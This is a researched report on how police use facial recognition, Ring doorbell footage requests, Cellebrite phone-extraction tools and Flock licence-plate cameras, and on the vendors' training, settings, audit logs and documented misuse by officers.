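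Christopher Gatlin was prosecuted after a weak facial recognition match. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, and a detective ran a search on a blurry still of one attacker, who wore a hood and a surgical mask. The system's user manual called for a high-quality image. The search returned several names, including Gatlin's. Under the city's policy, results were "nonscientific" and officers could not use them as the sole basis for any decision.

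Officers then showed six photos to the victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He first leaned towards another man. A detective urged him to picture the last two candidates in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

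The photo line-up did not independently corroborate the search, because both relied on the suspect's appearance. Software picks people who resemble the image, so a witness who saw the attacker will tend to find the same person familiar. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University, told the Post that police who follow a facial recognition search with a line-up may effectively "trick" the witness. Evidence such as phone location, fingerprints or a checked alibi avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on appearance.

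Human review of the candidates is also a weaker safeguard than the Oregon sheriff and Amazon assumed. People are poor at telling apart strangers who look alike. In Michigan, a trained state examiner looked through hundreds of possible matches and chose Robert Williams, whom Detroit police then wrongly arrested. A 2012 study cited by the Post found that fingerprint examiners made more false matches with prints at the top of a computer's list. Washington County's officers also saw their candidates in ranked order, each with a percentage.

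A higher threshold would not have helped Jason Vernau, who spent three days in a Miami jail in July 2024. The software identified him correctly, but a bank investigator had sent police footage of the wrong customer. The detectives never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction.

The Post knew of eight people who were wrongfully arrested after face searches. Seven were Black, and all eight cases were eventually dismissed. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* has since listed more cases, including arrests in July and August 2025, months after the Post published its findings. The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown because police seldom disclose that they used the software.

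### Federal agents who searched without training

Federal agencies told auditors that they, too, used face searches in criminal investigations only for leads or to identify possible victims. It was less certain that their staff knew how to treat a lead. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law-enforcement agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that all seven had started using outside face-search services without requiring training. Staff at the six agencies with usable data ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement. By April 2023, only two of the seven agencies required training.

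FBI officials told the bureau's internal reviewers that certain staff had to take training before using Clearview, but in practice the bureau only recommended it. Of 196 FBI staff who had accessed the service, 10 had completed facial-recognition training.

The agencies accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has closed seven:

- The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023, and the Justice Department issued an interim policy on facial recognition the same month.
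- Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration agency ICE, introduced a process in June 2024 under which only trained staff can get a Clearview account, with a yearly check.
- Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire, told staff to stop using them, and created a compulsory course for anyone who plans to use such a service in future.

The three open recommendations concern privacy requirements. Two are for the Justice Department and one is for Homeland Security. The Justice Department's two were still open in January 2026, with no expected completion date.

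ICE's change is probably the most reliable of these because agents can't get an account without the training, whereas the FBI's supposed requirement had existed only in conversation. But GAO counted searches and completed courses and did not measure whether trained agents made fewer mistakes. The Michigan examiner who picked out Williams had been trained.

### Whether police supervision is to blame

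Some commentators concluded from the Post's investigation that the vendors were not at fault. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) blamed "our institutions". Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* similarly summed up the findings as showing that police, rather than the software, make arrests.

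Much of the evidence supports them. Most of the 15 departments had a rule and broke it. In St. Louis both the policy and the manual warned against what the detective did, and he later agreed in court that his steps were not a reliable way to identify a suspect. No setting could have prevented police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, from arresting Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints pointed to somebody else. Mistaken witnesses are a much older problem than face searches and figure in more than a quarter of US exonerations since 1989. The failures occurred with several different systems, including ones run by police or state agencies, so no single vendor's sales talk can explain them.

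Supervisors can also change the outcome. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must find independent evidence before seeking an arrest warrant. That rule applies regardless of which software produced the name or what threshold it used.

The argument is less convincing as a defence of every vendor. Washington County's deputies had a careful guide because the county wrote one. Amazon, in two years of contact with the county, relied on a default and a blog post for the setting it considered essential. The Post's records show what officers did after a match, but mostly not what anyone had taught them beforehand. Gatlin's lawyer, Brooke Lima, asked, "What are police departments being told about how they can and should use this?"

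## Ring and Cellebrite: what vendor staff taught police to say

Vendors rarely publish what their staff tell police, but reporters obtained Ring's emails to police through public-records requests, and someone leaked a Cellebrite training video. Ring, which Amazon owns, makes video doorbells and home-security cameras. Cellebrite is an Israeli company whose equipment copies the contents of a seized phone, even without the passcode. Ring's staff advised officers on what to say to residents, while the Cellebrite trainer focused more on what officers said in court.

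### The police portal and the consent rule

In April 2018 Ring launched an online portal that let police ask camera owners for video. Any department that signed Ring's agreement got the portal free, according to Vice's *‘FUCK CRIME:’ Inside Ring’s Quest to Become Law Enforcement’s Best Friend*. More than 225 agencies had signed by April 2019, according to a police memo that Gizmodo obtained, and over 600 had signed by December.

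An officer investigating a burglary, for example, would mark an area on a map and choose a time period. Ring then alerted camera owners in the area, who could watch their recordings and send all, some or none of them. They could also opt out of the alerts. Owners saw a disclaimer that sharing "is absolutely your choice", Gizmodo reported. Officers did not need a warrant to ask, and until July 2019 they could see roughly where the owners lived.

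If an owner refused, police needed a legal order. In August 2019, Ring denied a report by the news site GovTech that police could simply get the video from Amazon. Ring said it gave governments customer information only on "a valid and binding legal demand", according to Engadget's *Amazon is reportedly teaching police how to get Ring footage* (2019). It added that it was working with the sheriff's office in Fresno County, California, "to ensure this is understood", which suggests that at least one police agency had got the rule wrong.

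A police memo from Pomona, also in California, told officers to ask Ring to preserve the video when owners were "uncooperative or unavailable". This was compatible with the rule because it gave police time to get a warrant before the recording was deleted. It also meant that police might still get the video after an owner refused.

### Advice on the "opt-in rate"

Two requests under New Jersey's public-records law produced Ring's correspondence with the police in Bloomfield. *Amazon/Ring Records from Bloomfield* (Marshall, 2019) contains 93 pages, and *Bloomfield, Ring* (Haskins, 2019) contains 148. The news site Vice published parts of the correspondence in August 2019, along with emails from nearby Maywood.

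On 1 May 2019 a Ring representative wrote to three Bloomfield officers to ask whether they needed help with the portal. The representative praised the department for posting alerts and replying to residents on Neighbors, Ring's free neighbourhood-watch app. The representative said this would be "critical in increasing the opt-in rate", the share of owners who agreed to hand over video.

Four weeks later the commander of the detective bureau complained that his requests for videos were getting no responses. The only video he had received came from a person the police had approached directly. He asked if there was anything the department could "blast out" to encourage owners to share. Ring's representative answered that the agencies with the best opt-in rates were active on social media, spoke at community meetings and spread the word in person.

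In Maywood, a "Partner Success Associate", Ring's name for customer-success staff, congratulated an officer on sending a first video request so quickly ("awesome!!") and advised the department to pair every request with a public post on Neighbors. The post would explain the request and reach people who had no camera but might know something, and Ring supplied a sample.

Most of this advice is harmless individually. An owner who has read about the burglary can make a better decision about sharing footage than one who gets an alert without details. In the published emails, nobody at Ring told officers to threaten residents or imply that they had to share. An officer in Edgewood, Washington, told colleagues that the portal only sped up what police already did, which was going door to door to ask camera owners for footage.

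But a consent rule exists so that people can say no, and Ring's staff treated the number who said yes as a score to improve. Bloomfield residents may have stayed silent because they did not want to give the police their recordings, but Ring's representative treated the silence as a publicity problem. Engadget pointed out that owners may also find it awkward to refuse the police. A campaign to raise the consent rate will therefore probably bring in some people who would rather have declined. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, also objected, in comments to Vice, that requests cost the police nothing, so officers could send them even for petty crimes and then keep the footage indefinitely.

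Ring's staff therefore kept to the wording of the rule while weakening its purpose. Every owner still had to agree before sending anything. It is unclear whether the advice worked. Ring gave Bloomfield no figures for its best-performing cities, and the one video the detectives got came from a conversation.

### Scripts and the right to approve statements

Ring also wrote much of what the police said about it. According to Vice's *The Secret Scripts Amazon Gives to Cops to Promote Ring Surveillance Cameras*, it sent the police in Topeka, Kansas, a spreadsheet of 46 ready-made comments to post on its Neighbors app. Some asked residents for video. One apologised to a crime victim for the long wait to hear from a detective and offered a free home-security survey. Another mentioned Ring's doorbell and floodlight cameras, but added that the app accepted video from any brand and that residents should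 do their own research. Topeka's police said they had not used the file as a guide.

Other departments were less independent. Maywood posted Ring's Facebook and Twitter announcements unchanged, and its press release followed a Ring template with a blank for the agency's quote. At least 33 departments copied the same suggested tweet inviting residents to download Neighbors. Maywood also received model answers to questions from the public. If someone asked how the partnership helped, officers were to talk about sharing crime news with neighbours. The answer Vice quotes does not mention that police could now ask residents for their recordings.

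Officers were free to ignore the sample comments, but their contracts restricted what they could say to the press. All the agreements that Vice reviewed required police to submit public statements about Ring to the company for approval and to keep the terms secret. Bloomfield officers were reprimanded for speaking about Ring without its consent. Gizmodo found that Ring removed the words "surveillance" and "security cameras" from a quote by the chief of police in Ewing, New Jersey, so as not to "confuse" residents, though Ring representatives sometimes called the products "motion surveillance cameras" themselves.

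The police in Boca Raton, Florida, negotiated better terms. City attorneys objected that secrecy would break Florida's public-records laws, and one of them wrote that the clause on press releases seemed valuable to Ring only as advertising. Ring accepted an exception for those laws and dropped the joint press release, although each side could still veto the other's statements. At Ring's request, the department still kept quiet about the partnership for nearly three weeks. Ring had wanted 50 days, so that a separate offer of $100 off its doorbells for 200 residents would get the public's full attention.

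Ring's control over police statements further weakened the consent rule. Residents deciding whether to share a recording or buy a camera would reasonably have taken a police chief's words as independent advice, since they could not have known that the company selling the cameras had edited them.

### What Ring gained

The advice about posting also brought Ring new customers. Police requests reached only people who used Neighbors, and the app was full of clips from Ring cameras, so it was in effect an advertisement for them. One message to Bloomfield read, "The more users you have, the more useful the information you can collect." A "best practices" guide that Ring gave to police in Addison, Illinois, had a page headed "Driving Neighbors App Downloads".

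Ring rewarded departments that recruited users for its Neighbors app. An officer in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, described a deal that would give police 100 free devices for every 2,000 new users. Elsewhere, Ring supplied departments with up to 40 "seed cameras" to raffle or give away, and would send more if residents downloaded the app through the department's link. Some contracts, such as the one in Lakeland, Florida, required police to "encourage adoption" of the app.

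Ring's staff compared police departments by how many app downloads they produced. "App downloads at 273!" one employee told the police in Green Bay, Wisconsin, adding that they were in second place among all departments. An officer wrote back to ask how many more downloads it would take to be first. Another vendor, Clearview, was handing out unlimited invitations in Green Bay a year later.

A Florida officer warned subordinates that "Officers are NOT sales reps for RING", but added that the department did want to encourage downloads of Ring's app. At Fort Lauderdale's neighbourhood-watch meetings, officers raffled off free Ring devices and had orders to make sure, as far as practicable, that the winners had installed the app.

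Advice can serve a vendor's commercial interest and still be right. A department with more Neighbors users would probably get more video, so Ring's and the detectives' interests mostly coincided. Residents, however, had an interest in choosing freely whether to share video, and neither the officer asking for it nor the employee coaching the officer had much reason to protect that choice.

### Ring's reply and the successor tool

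In its defence, Ring told Vice that it offered "best practices", templates and educational materials for departments to use "at their discretion", and told Gizmodo that it reviewed statements to make sure they represented its products accurately. Ring's claim about discretion is fair for the sample comments, which Topeka apparently did not use, but not for the approval clauses, which departments had to follow once they had signed.

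In 2021 Ring changed the tool itself, moving police requests from private emails to public posts on Neighbors so anyone using the app could see what a department was asking for, according to News 12 (2024). Ring also reserves the right to share footage without consent in limited circumstances, and it disclosed in mid-2022 that it had done so with 11 videos.

Ring shut down the request tool on 24 January 2024. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had long campaigned against the arrangement. In *Ring Announces It Will No Longer Facilitate Police Requests* (2024), EFF called the shutdown a step in the right direction and hoped it would be permanent.

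Its hope lasted about 20 months. On 4 September 2025 Ring (2025) began to roll out Community Requests, which police send through the evidence-storage system of Axon, a maker of police equipment. Several of the new settings protect an owner's refusal better than the 2019 portal did:

- Police must state the type of incident, the area, the period and an investigation code, and Ring reviews each request before publishing it.
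- They can't see who received a request or who ignored it.
- Ring no longer tells agencies how many cameras or Neighbors users there are in their area. In 2019 it often used those numbers to attract police, and sometimes supplied maps of active cameras.
- A department can't edit or delete a request once it is public, and owners have 60 days to respond.

When owners share a clip, the investigator also automatically receives their home address and email address, according to the instructions for agencies in Ring's *Community Request*.

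Ring still coaches the police, but much of the coaching is now public. Its help pages for agencies offer a press kit with talking points, listed in *Community Outreach Material*, and a ready-made post announcing that the department has joined. In its onboarding steps, Ring suggests posting once or twice a week to stay visible in residents' feeds. This is much the same advice that Bloomfield received, without the talk of opt-in rates.

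In 2026 Ring cancelled a plan to bring Flock Safety, a licence-plate-reader company, into Community Requests, but kept Axon. In August it announced a new encryption system under which it deletes its copy of the keys to a customer's videos after 24 hours. The rollout began in September, and Amazon says the system will be the default worldwide once the rollout is complete. Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* reports Ring's claim that, for customers who have the system, it can answer a warrant only with account details and encrypted video files. Even Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page that urges people to turn their cameras off, calls this a victory.

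The change makes the owner's consent more important. When Ring can no longer supply readable video, police will have to persuade the owner to share it or get a court order against the owner, and persuasion is easier. What vendor staff teach officers about asking owners for video will then affect more cases than it did in 2019.

### Cellebrite's training video

Ring's coaching concerned a rule that the public could read, but a senior Cellebrite employee taught police to keep quiet about how they got into phones, a subject that the company's public statements did not cover. In a video whose transcript the news site TechCrunch published in August 2023, the employee told police that the data solves the crime, and said of how they got into the phone, "let's try to keep that as hush hush as possible". The employee did not want techniques to leak through disclosure to the defence or officers' testimony,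 according to AppleInsider's *Cellebrite trains law enforcement to maintain iPhone-hacking secrets*.

Nott reports in *Cellebrite Asks Law Enforcement Clients to Keep Its Phone Hacking Tech Secret* that Cellebrite advised officers not to discuss the advanced functions in person, by phone, by email or in online groups. It also advised them to limit what they put in court reports and internal manuals, because outsiders could request these documents under freedom-of-information law or during a laboratory audit.

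Cellebrite had serious reasons for this secrecy. Its tools exploit flaws in phone software, and if a manufacturer learns of a flaw and fixes it, police everywhere lose the method. The employee also warned that criminals who knew which apps the police could read would switch to apps that were harder to break. Secrecy also protected the company's investment in research. Police keep other methods confidential on similar grounds.

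Lawyers object to keeping the method from the court. A judge who authorises a search should know what the police intend to do. Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, argued that people who don't know how police obtained the evidence can't ask a judge to exclude it. Extraction may also go wrong or exceed the warrant, and the defence can't check without some account of the process.

The video made the two sides' concerns seem harder to reconcile than they are. A court can examine a sensitive technique in a closed hearing, or let defence experts see it under an order not to disclose it. Either would let the judge examine the flaw while keeping it from the manufacturer and the public. In the quoted passages, the employee suggested neither option and treated disclosure in court as another kind of leak.

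Techdirt's *Despite Everyone Knowing Cellebrite Devices Can Be Used To Break Into Locked*, a commentary on a technology blog, went further and accused the company of inviting police into a conspiracy to lie to courts. The quoted words don't support that, because an officer could follow the advice and still name the tool, describe in general terms what it did and give the details only if a judge ordered it. However, TechCrunch also reported that Cellebrite asked agencies to keep secret that they had used its products at all. If an officer complied, the defence might never know to ask about them.

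Cellebrite's spokesperson, Victor Cooper, replied that the company did not advise customers to break any law or forensic standard. He said it would keep developing its training to find statements that listeners "could" interpret improperly, but he did not answer when TechCrunch asked whether the training content would change.

Cellebrite says publicly that its products support "forensically sound, lawfully sanctioned investigations". A judge, auditor or city council relying on such statements would have had no reason to suspect that the training covered what to leave out of testimony. Once Ring's emails were public, Bloomfield residents could compare them with the company's consent rule. Cellebrite had no public rule about courtroom secrecy to compare its training with, so only a leak could reveal the practice.

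### Customers that Cellebrite cut off

Cellebrite has punished customers for misuse more severely than Clearview, Amazon or Ring are known to have done. In the best-documented case, Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian police and intelligence had used Cellebrite's equipment on the phones of journalists and activists outside any lawful process, and had then infected some of the phones with spyware. Cellebrite (2024) promised to investigate. On 25 February 2025 it announced that it was temporarily stopping "the relevant customers" from using its products, but did not name them.

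Publicity alone had not stopped the police from using Cellebrite. SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025) reports that Amnesty found they had used it on the phone of a student activist detained on 25 December, after Amnesty's report came out. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) welcomed the cut-off as a critical first step, but called on Cellebrite to overhaul its customer checks before restoring any licence there.

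Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*, by a research group that examines phones for traces of surveillance, lists other withdrawals and two cases in which it found none:

| Customers in | How the problem came to light | What Cellebrite did |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | An Israeli lawyer's court petition about Russia in September 2020; concern over repression in Belarus | Cancelled contracts in March 2021 |
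| Bangladesh | A campaign by the rights group Access Now against Cellebrite's stock-market listing | Announced its exit in 2021 |
| China and Hong Kong | Reports of searches of detained protesters' phones in Hong Kong, and wider concern about China | Said it would stop sales |
| Serbia | Amnesty's report of December 2024 | Stopped the relevant customers' use in February 2025 |
| Jordan | Citizen Lab's examination of activists' phones | No cancellation found |
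| Kenya | Citizen Lab's examination of a phone seized from the politician Boniface Mwangi in July 2025 | No cancellation found |

In every case outsiders raised the alarm. Citizen Lab concludes that Cellebrite reacts selectively, and only after exposure. Cellebrite can answer that since 2020 it has voluntarily stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries, far more than appear in any list of scandals, and that it reviews every country at least once a year. But it has not published how it makes these decisions, so outsiders can't tell how many of those countries it left because of its own checks.

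The secrecy taught in the video makes abuses harder for outsiders to detect. Researchers learned of several from traces on phones, which they could examine only after the police had returned them. In the case of Andrey Pivovarov, a Russian opposition activist, Citizen Lab also had an expert report that Russian investigators gave him during his prosecution. The report named the Cellebrite products they had used and some of their search terms, including the names of opposition figures. If the investigators had kept the method "hush hush", Citizen Lab would have had only the traces. Citizen Lab now wants Cellebrite to leave a unique customer identifier on every phone its tools copy, so that anyone investigating an abuse could tell which agency was responsible.

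The Pivovarov case also shows that cutting off a customer can have little effect. Russian authorities broke into his phone around 17 June 2021, three months after Cellebrite had cancelled its Russian contracts. Cancellation stopped the updates, but the equipment could run offline and kept working. Cellebrite told Citizen Lab in 2026 that any such use was "entirely unauthorized" and that the old hardware would not work on modern phones. It had worked on Pivovarov's iPhone 12, however, and he received a four-year sentence. In Hong Kong, police reportedly kept getting both the tools and the updates through resellers.

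Cellebrite says it is moving all its customers to subscriptions, and that devices will stop working as soon as a licence expires. This should prevent a repeat of the Russian case, in which equipment remained useful long after the contract ended. A customer that has just renewed will still be able to use its devices until the licence runs out, unless Cellebrite can switch them off sooner. Cellebrite already claims that power in its licence agreement, but according to Citizen Lab, earlier reports suggest that the remote switch was missing or did not work.

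## Flock Safety: settings, search reasons and audits in a licence-plate network

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, leases out roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. A police officer can search for a plate, or for a description such as a white minivan with bumper stickers, and see where and when the cameras recorded the car. Flock put up its first camera in 2017. By August 2026 it had more than 120,000, which recorded 20 billion plates a month, and about 7,000 law-enforcement agencies used the system.

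Police agree in their contracts with Flock to search only for "bona fide investigations" of crime. Flock's training guides also encourage officers to use the search tool only for police work, whereas Clearview invited officers to search for their friends. But Flock's settings were much looser. For years an officer could give almost any reason for a search, and some cities' cameras were open to outside agencies without the cities knowing.

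### Lookups, logs and the incentive to share

An officer doesn't need a warrant to search. How many cameras the search covers depends on what other departments have agreed to share:

- In one-to-one sharing, a department opens its cameras to particular agencies, or to all those within a certain distance.
- Statewide lookup opens them to every agency in the state that has joined.
- National Lookup does the same across the country, but only for searches on a complete plate number.

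A department can use National Lookup to search other members' cameras only if it also shares its own data, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. A town with ten cameras can gain access to tens of thousands, but its detectives lose that access if the town stops sharing its data. Flock told police in its sales material that national search came "for FREE" with any subscription, according to an older ACLU paper. Flock has good examples of why police want it, such as finding kidnapped children and missing pensioners who have crossed a state line. But each new member also makes the network more useful to the others, and so easier for Flock to sell. Many agencies turned on the national tool, "sometimes unknowingly", according to The Daily Herald's *Records*, an article about Snohomish County, Washington.

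The audit log is supposed to keep all this in check. In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), chief executive Garrett Langley says the system permanently saves every search and its stated reason. Every agency whose cameras the search covered gets a copy in a record called the network audit. A police chief can therefore review searches of the town's cameras by outsiders as well as searches by the town's own officers.

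Few chiefs could review all these searches by hand. A department that joins the national network would have to review around 150,000 searches a week, according to an estimate by van Pelt in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. Van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes police search logs and opposes mass surveillance. Flock itself called the old auditing process "manual, tedious, and reactive" in a press release carried in AugustaCEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026).

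### Mountain View: two lookups that the police did not know about

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, believed it had prevented uncontrolled sharing of plate data. California bans police from giving this data to agencies outside the state, and the city also required Californian agencies to get its police department's approval first. Its first Flock camera began operating on 14 August 2024.

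National Lookup was active on that camera from the first day until some time in November. Federal agencies, including an Air Force base in Virginia and offices of the firearms bureau ATF in Kentucky and Tennessee, ran searches that included the camera. According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock turned the setting on without the police department's permission or knowledge. Flock had not kept the records that would show whether any of the searches found a match.

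Statewide lookup lasted much longer, from the first camera until the police turned it off on 5 January 2026. By then it covered 29 of the city's 30 cameras. The police had approved about 75 outside agencies. Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, found that more than 250 other agencies had run roughly 600,000 searches of the city's data between December 2024 and December 2025.

That number overstates outsiders' interest in Mountain View, because a statewide search covers every member's cameras at once. An officer at the far end of the state looking for a stolen car would have added one to the total. The newspaper could not check what the searches were for because the police had blacked out the reasons before releasing the log.

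The police had audited the system regularly but looked mainly at their own officers' searches. They found the open lookups only in a deeper review, prompted partly by the newspaper's public-records request.

A Flock spokeswoman said the settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). In its report to the council, the police department acknowledged that an administrator could switch either lookup on or off with a "single click", which partly supports Flock's claim. But the department also said in the report, quoted in Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026), that Flock had never mentioned the tools in its "implementation calls, meetings, tutorial, onboarding or related presentations". Flock could not say how the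 settings had come to be on, because the system did not log changes to settings when the cameras were installed.

The city's accusation is unproven because the log is missing, but a cause on Flock's side seems more likely than an accidental click by a police employee, because other Californian cities had the same problem. In November 2025 the police chief of Santa Cruz told his council that Flock had identified violations of state law "within their system architecture" that affected agencies across California, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed*. But some of the sharing in the state was deliberate. California's attorney general is suing the police department in El Cajon for allegedly giving plate data to more than 100 out-of-state agencies despite repeated warnings.

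Flock gradually accepted more of the blame. On 3 February 2026, Flock Safety (2026) emailed its Californian customers that they had always been able to see their sharing settings, but admitted that "clearer guidance and stronger safeguards" would have helped them comply. It had disabled National Lookup for every Californian agency in March 2025, but this did not affect statewide lookup, which state law allows but Mountain View's policy did not. A month after the email, the company took "full accountability" for out-of-state access, whatever the cause, and announced that it now logged every change to sharing settings (Flock Safety, *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California*, 2026).

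Berkeley's Police Accountability Board thinks the contract made such surprises possible. In *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the board points to a clause that lets Flock upgrade its platform without the customer's consent. The board wanted Flock to get the city's written consent before activating any feature that affects who can see the data.

Mountain View's police share some responsibility, since they could have checked the sharing page at any time in 17 months. But people rarely look for a setting they haven't been told about. If both lookups had been off by default, as some AI companies' riskier functions are, the department's ignorance of them would have done no harm.

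The police chief, Mike Canfield, turned off all the cameras on 2 February. He had passed Flock's assurances on to residents and now knew they "were not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice", Mountain View Voice reported. The council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract, for which the city had paid $154,650. By the chief's count, the cameras had helped in 194 burglary cases and helped identify or arrest 41 suspects. Flock told Mountain View Voice that it hoped to work with the city again and still served almost 350 others in California.

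### Sales demonstrations on Dunwoody's cameras

A resident of Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, used a public-records request to get the logs of who had opened the city's cameras. He found that Flock's sales employees had been using the cameras to show the product to police departments around the country, although Flock's website assured the public that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage". According to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*, the employees had opened cameras at a playground, a school and a Jewish community centre, including its pool and gymnastics room.

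Flock confirmed the demonstrations but objected to the suggestion that its staff had spied on children. The company said Dunwoody belonged to its "demo partner program" and had authorised selected Flock employees to demonstrate new products there. It also said the resident could complain only because Flock keeps access logs and lets the public request them.

The logs mostly support Flock against the accusation of spying. According to van Pelt in *The Platform*, Flock's vice-president for business development ran more than 400 searches on Dunwoody's account in 2025. They included "unicycle", "ice cream truck" and "rocket car", which look like a salesman's tests of what the software can recognise.

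But Dunwoody could not give permission for cameras that other people owned. Several of the vice-president's searches covered nearly 900 other camera networks, and two covered 6,350. Van Pelt adds that other departments' logs recorded the searches as Dunwoody's, so a chief elsewhere who checked the log would have seen a police search. The community centre's cameras were private, and Flock says such access is for "crime-solving and security purposes", which do not include sales demonstrations.

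Flock agreed to stop using Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations and said it would train employees to hold demonstrations only in more public places, such as shop car parks. The city council renewed the contract despite several residents' objections.

### What officers type as a reason

Flock has always required officers to give a reason for a search. In June 2025 Langley wrote that agencies should decide in their own policies how officers fill in the reason field. Many agencies evidently did not set such a policy, or did not check that officers followed it. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, requested the city's logs and found that 85 per cent of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs", and less than 3 per cent were linked to a criminal case. The national logs that van Pelt collected contain hundreds of thousands of entries that give only "inv", "sus" or "test"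 as the reason.

Officers who gave more detailed search reasons sometimes revealed uses that the cameras' owners had forbidden. An audit by Berkeley's police found that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* describes more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police ran for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus.

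Flock has changed the field several times since:

| Version | What the officer enters | How an officer can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Any words | Type "inv" |
| Word filter, from June 2025 | Any words except blocked ones | Leave out the blocked word |
| Drop-down list, compulsory in California since December 2025 | An offence from a standard list | Pick a plausible offence |
| Case code, optional since July 2025, compulsory by January 2027 | The code of a specific case | Reuse the code of a real case |

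Flock introduced a filter in Illinois that blocks a search of the state's data if the reason entered contains a forbidden term. Illinois law bars outside police from searching local cameras over abortion or immigration, and Flock had discovered agencies elsewhere giving those reasons. It extended the filter to California in July 2025. However, ACLU (2026) notes that officers soon realised they could get a search through by entering "investigation", or even "hehehe".

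A word filter mainly stops people who describe their purpose honestly. In 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. Flock says police were looking for a missing person because her family feared she was hurt and had asked for help. EFF objects that the officer still gave her suspected abortion as a reason to track her across the country. Under the later filter, an officer who mentioned the abortion would get no results from Illinois, but one who typed "missing person" would. The log would then no longer mention the abortion, whatever the officer's motive.

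According to van Pelt, a December 2025 bulletin from a Houston anti-drug-trafficking programme advised officers to make their search reasons "as vague as permissible", giving "Investigation" as the example. An FBI supervisor in Atlanta forwarded it to other agencies. The advice came from police, after activists had begun publishing search logs, and it defeated much of the purpose of Flock's reason field.

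The case code is the most promising version because an auditor can compare it with the case file. If an officer claims to be investigating a burglary, the file should show what the car had to do with it. Officers can reuse a genuine number, as EFF argues, but a supervisor who opens the file may then catch the lie. An entry such as "inv" gives the supervisor nothing to check. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told The Washington Post that the requirement could make "lying harder and detection easier" in a department managed well enough to care.

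### More training, less detail in the shared log

In August 2025 Langley admitted that Flock had given the public inaccurate information. The company had run limited pilots with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and had not set up separate permissions to keep those users within local rules. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025), he paused the pilots and promised a "robust investment in training". Staff would contact customers directly to offer more training on sharing settings and user roles.

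At least some of that help was specific. In December a Flock customer-success manager recorded a tutorial for the police in Olympia, Washington, on how to stop sharing data with out-of-state agencies and remove old users. She told them that staying out of the statewide and national lookups would "be good in terms of auditing purposes". She was teaching a customer to use less of the network, even though Flock has a commercial interest in a larger one. But Mountain View's statewide lookup stayed on for more than four months after Langley's promise, so any outreach to that city did not reveal it.

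Van Pelt, who published the tutorial, also noticed that the manager had logged into Olympia's account with her own staff credentials, and that her screen included a button that would end the city's access to another department's cameras. Flock's *Controlled Access* page says that each agency controls its own settings and that "Sharing never happens automatically". The tutorial doesn't disprove this, but it shows that Flock's staff could also change a customer's sharing settings.

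In the same month Flock made the shared log less informative. It told customers in an email, which van Pelt reproduces, that network audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description or the free-text reason. Flock said this would protect officers and active investigations. It also suggested that customers consider moving temporarily from nationwide to statewide lookup. Less than six weeks earlier, in *Policy Pulse* on Flock's own blog, Thomas (2025) had described transparency as "the living record that shows every search".

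Officers had been pasting confidential material into the reason field, and Flock's system copied it to thousands of agencies. Van Pelt's own example contains a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history. He argues that Flock could have addressed this by limiting the length of the field instead. A limit would have kept out whole police reports, but a name and date of birth would still have fit.

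The change made it harder for departments to check one another. Before it, a chief could notice that an officer in another state had searched the same plate forty times. Without the plate and the officer's name, those searches appeared as unrelated entries in a long list. The officer's own department apparently kept the full record, so catching misuse now depended more on that department.

### Officers who tracked their partners

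A Washington Post investigation published in August 2026 found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused, charged or convicted of misusing licence-plate readers. It is also available as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Of the 50 cases, 46 involved Flock's system. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet.

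One of the women was Marci Bakely, whose former boyfriend was the police chief of Braselton, Georgia. He looked up her car and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. He had told her he looked only once, but she learned otherwise by entering her plate on van Pelt's website, which had the search logs. State agents arrested him in November 2025 on charges including stalking, and he died before trial.

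Flock answered that such officers were a small share of its 140,000 active users. The Post's 46 cases amount to about one user in 3,000, but they include only those that somebody noticed and reported. The Post confirmed more than a dozen others within about a week of publication. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against these cameras, lists over 200 incidents in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), though that list also includes wrongful stops.

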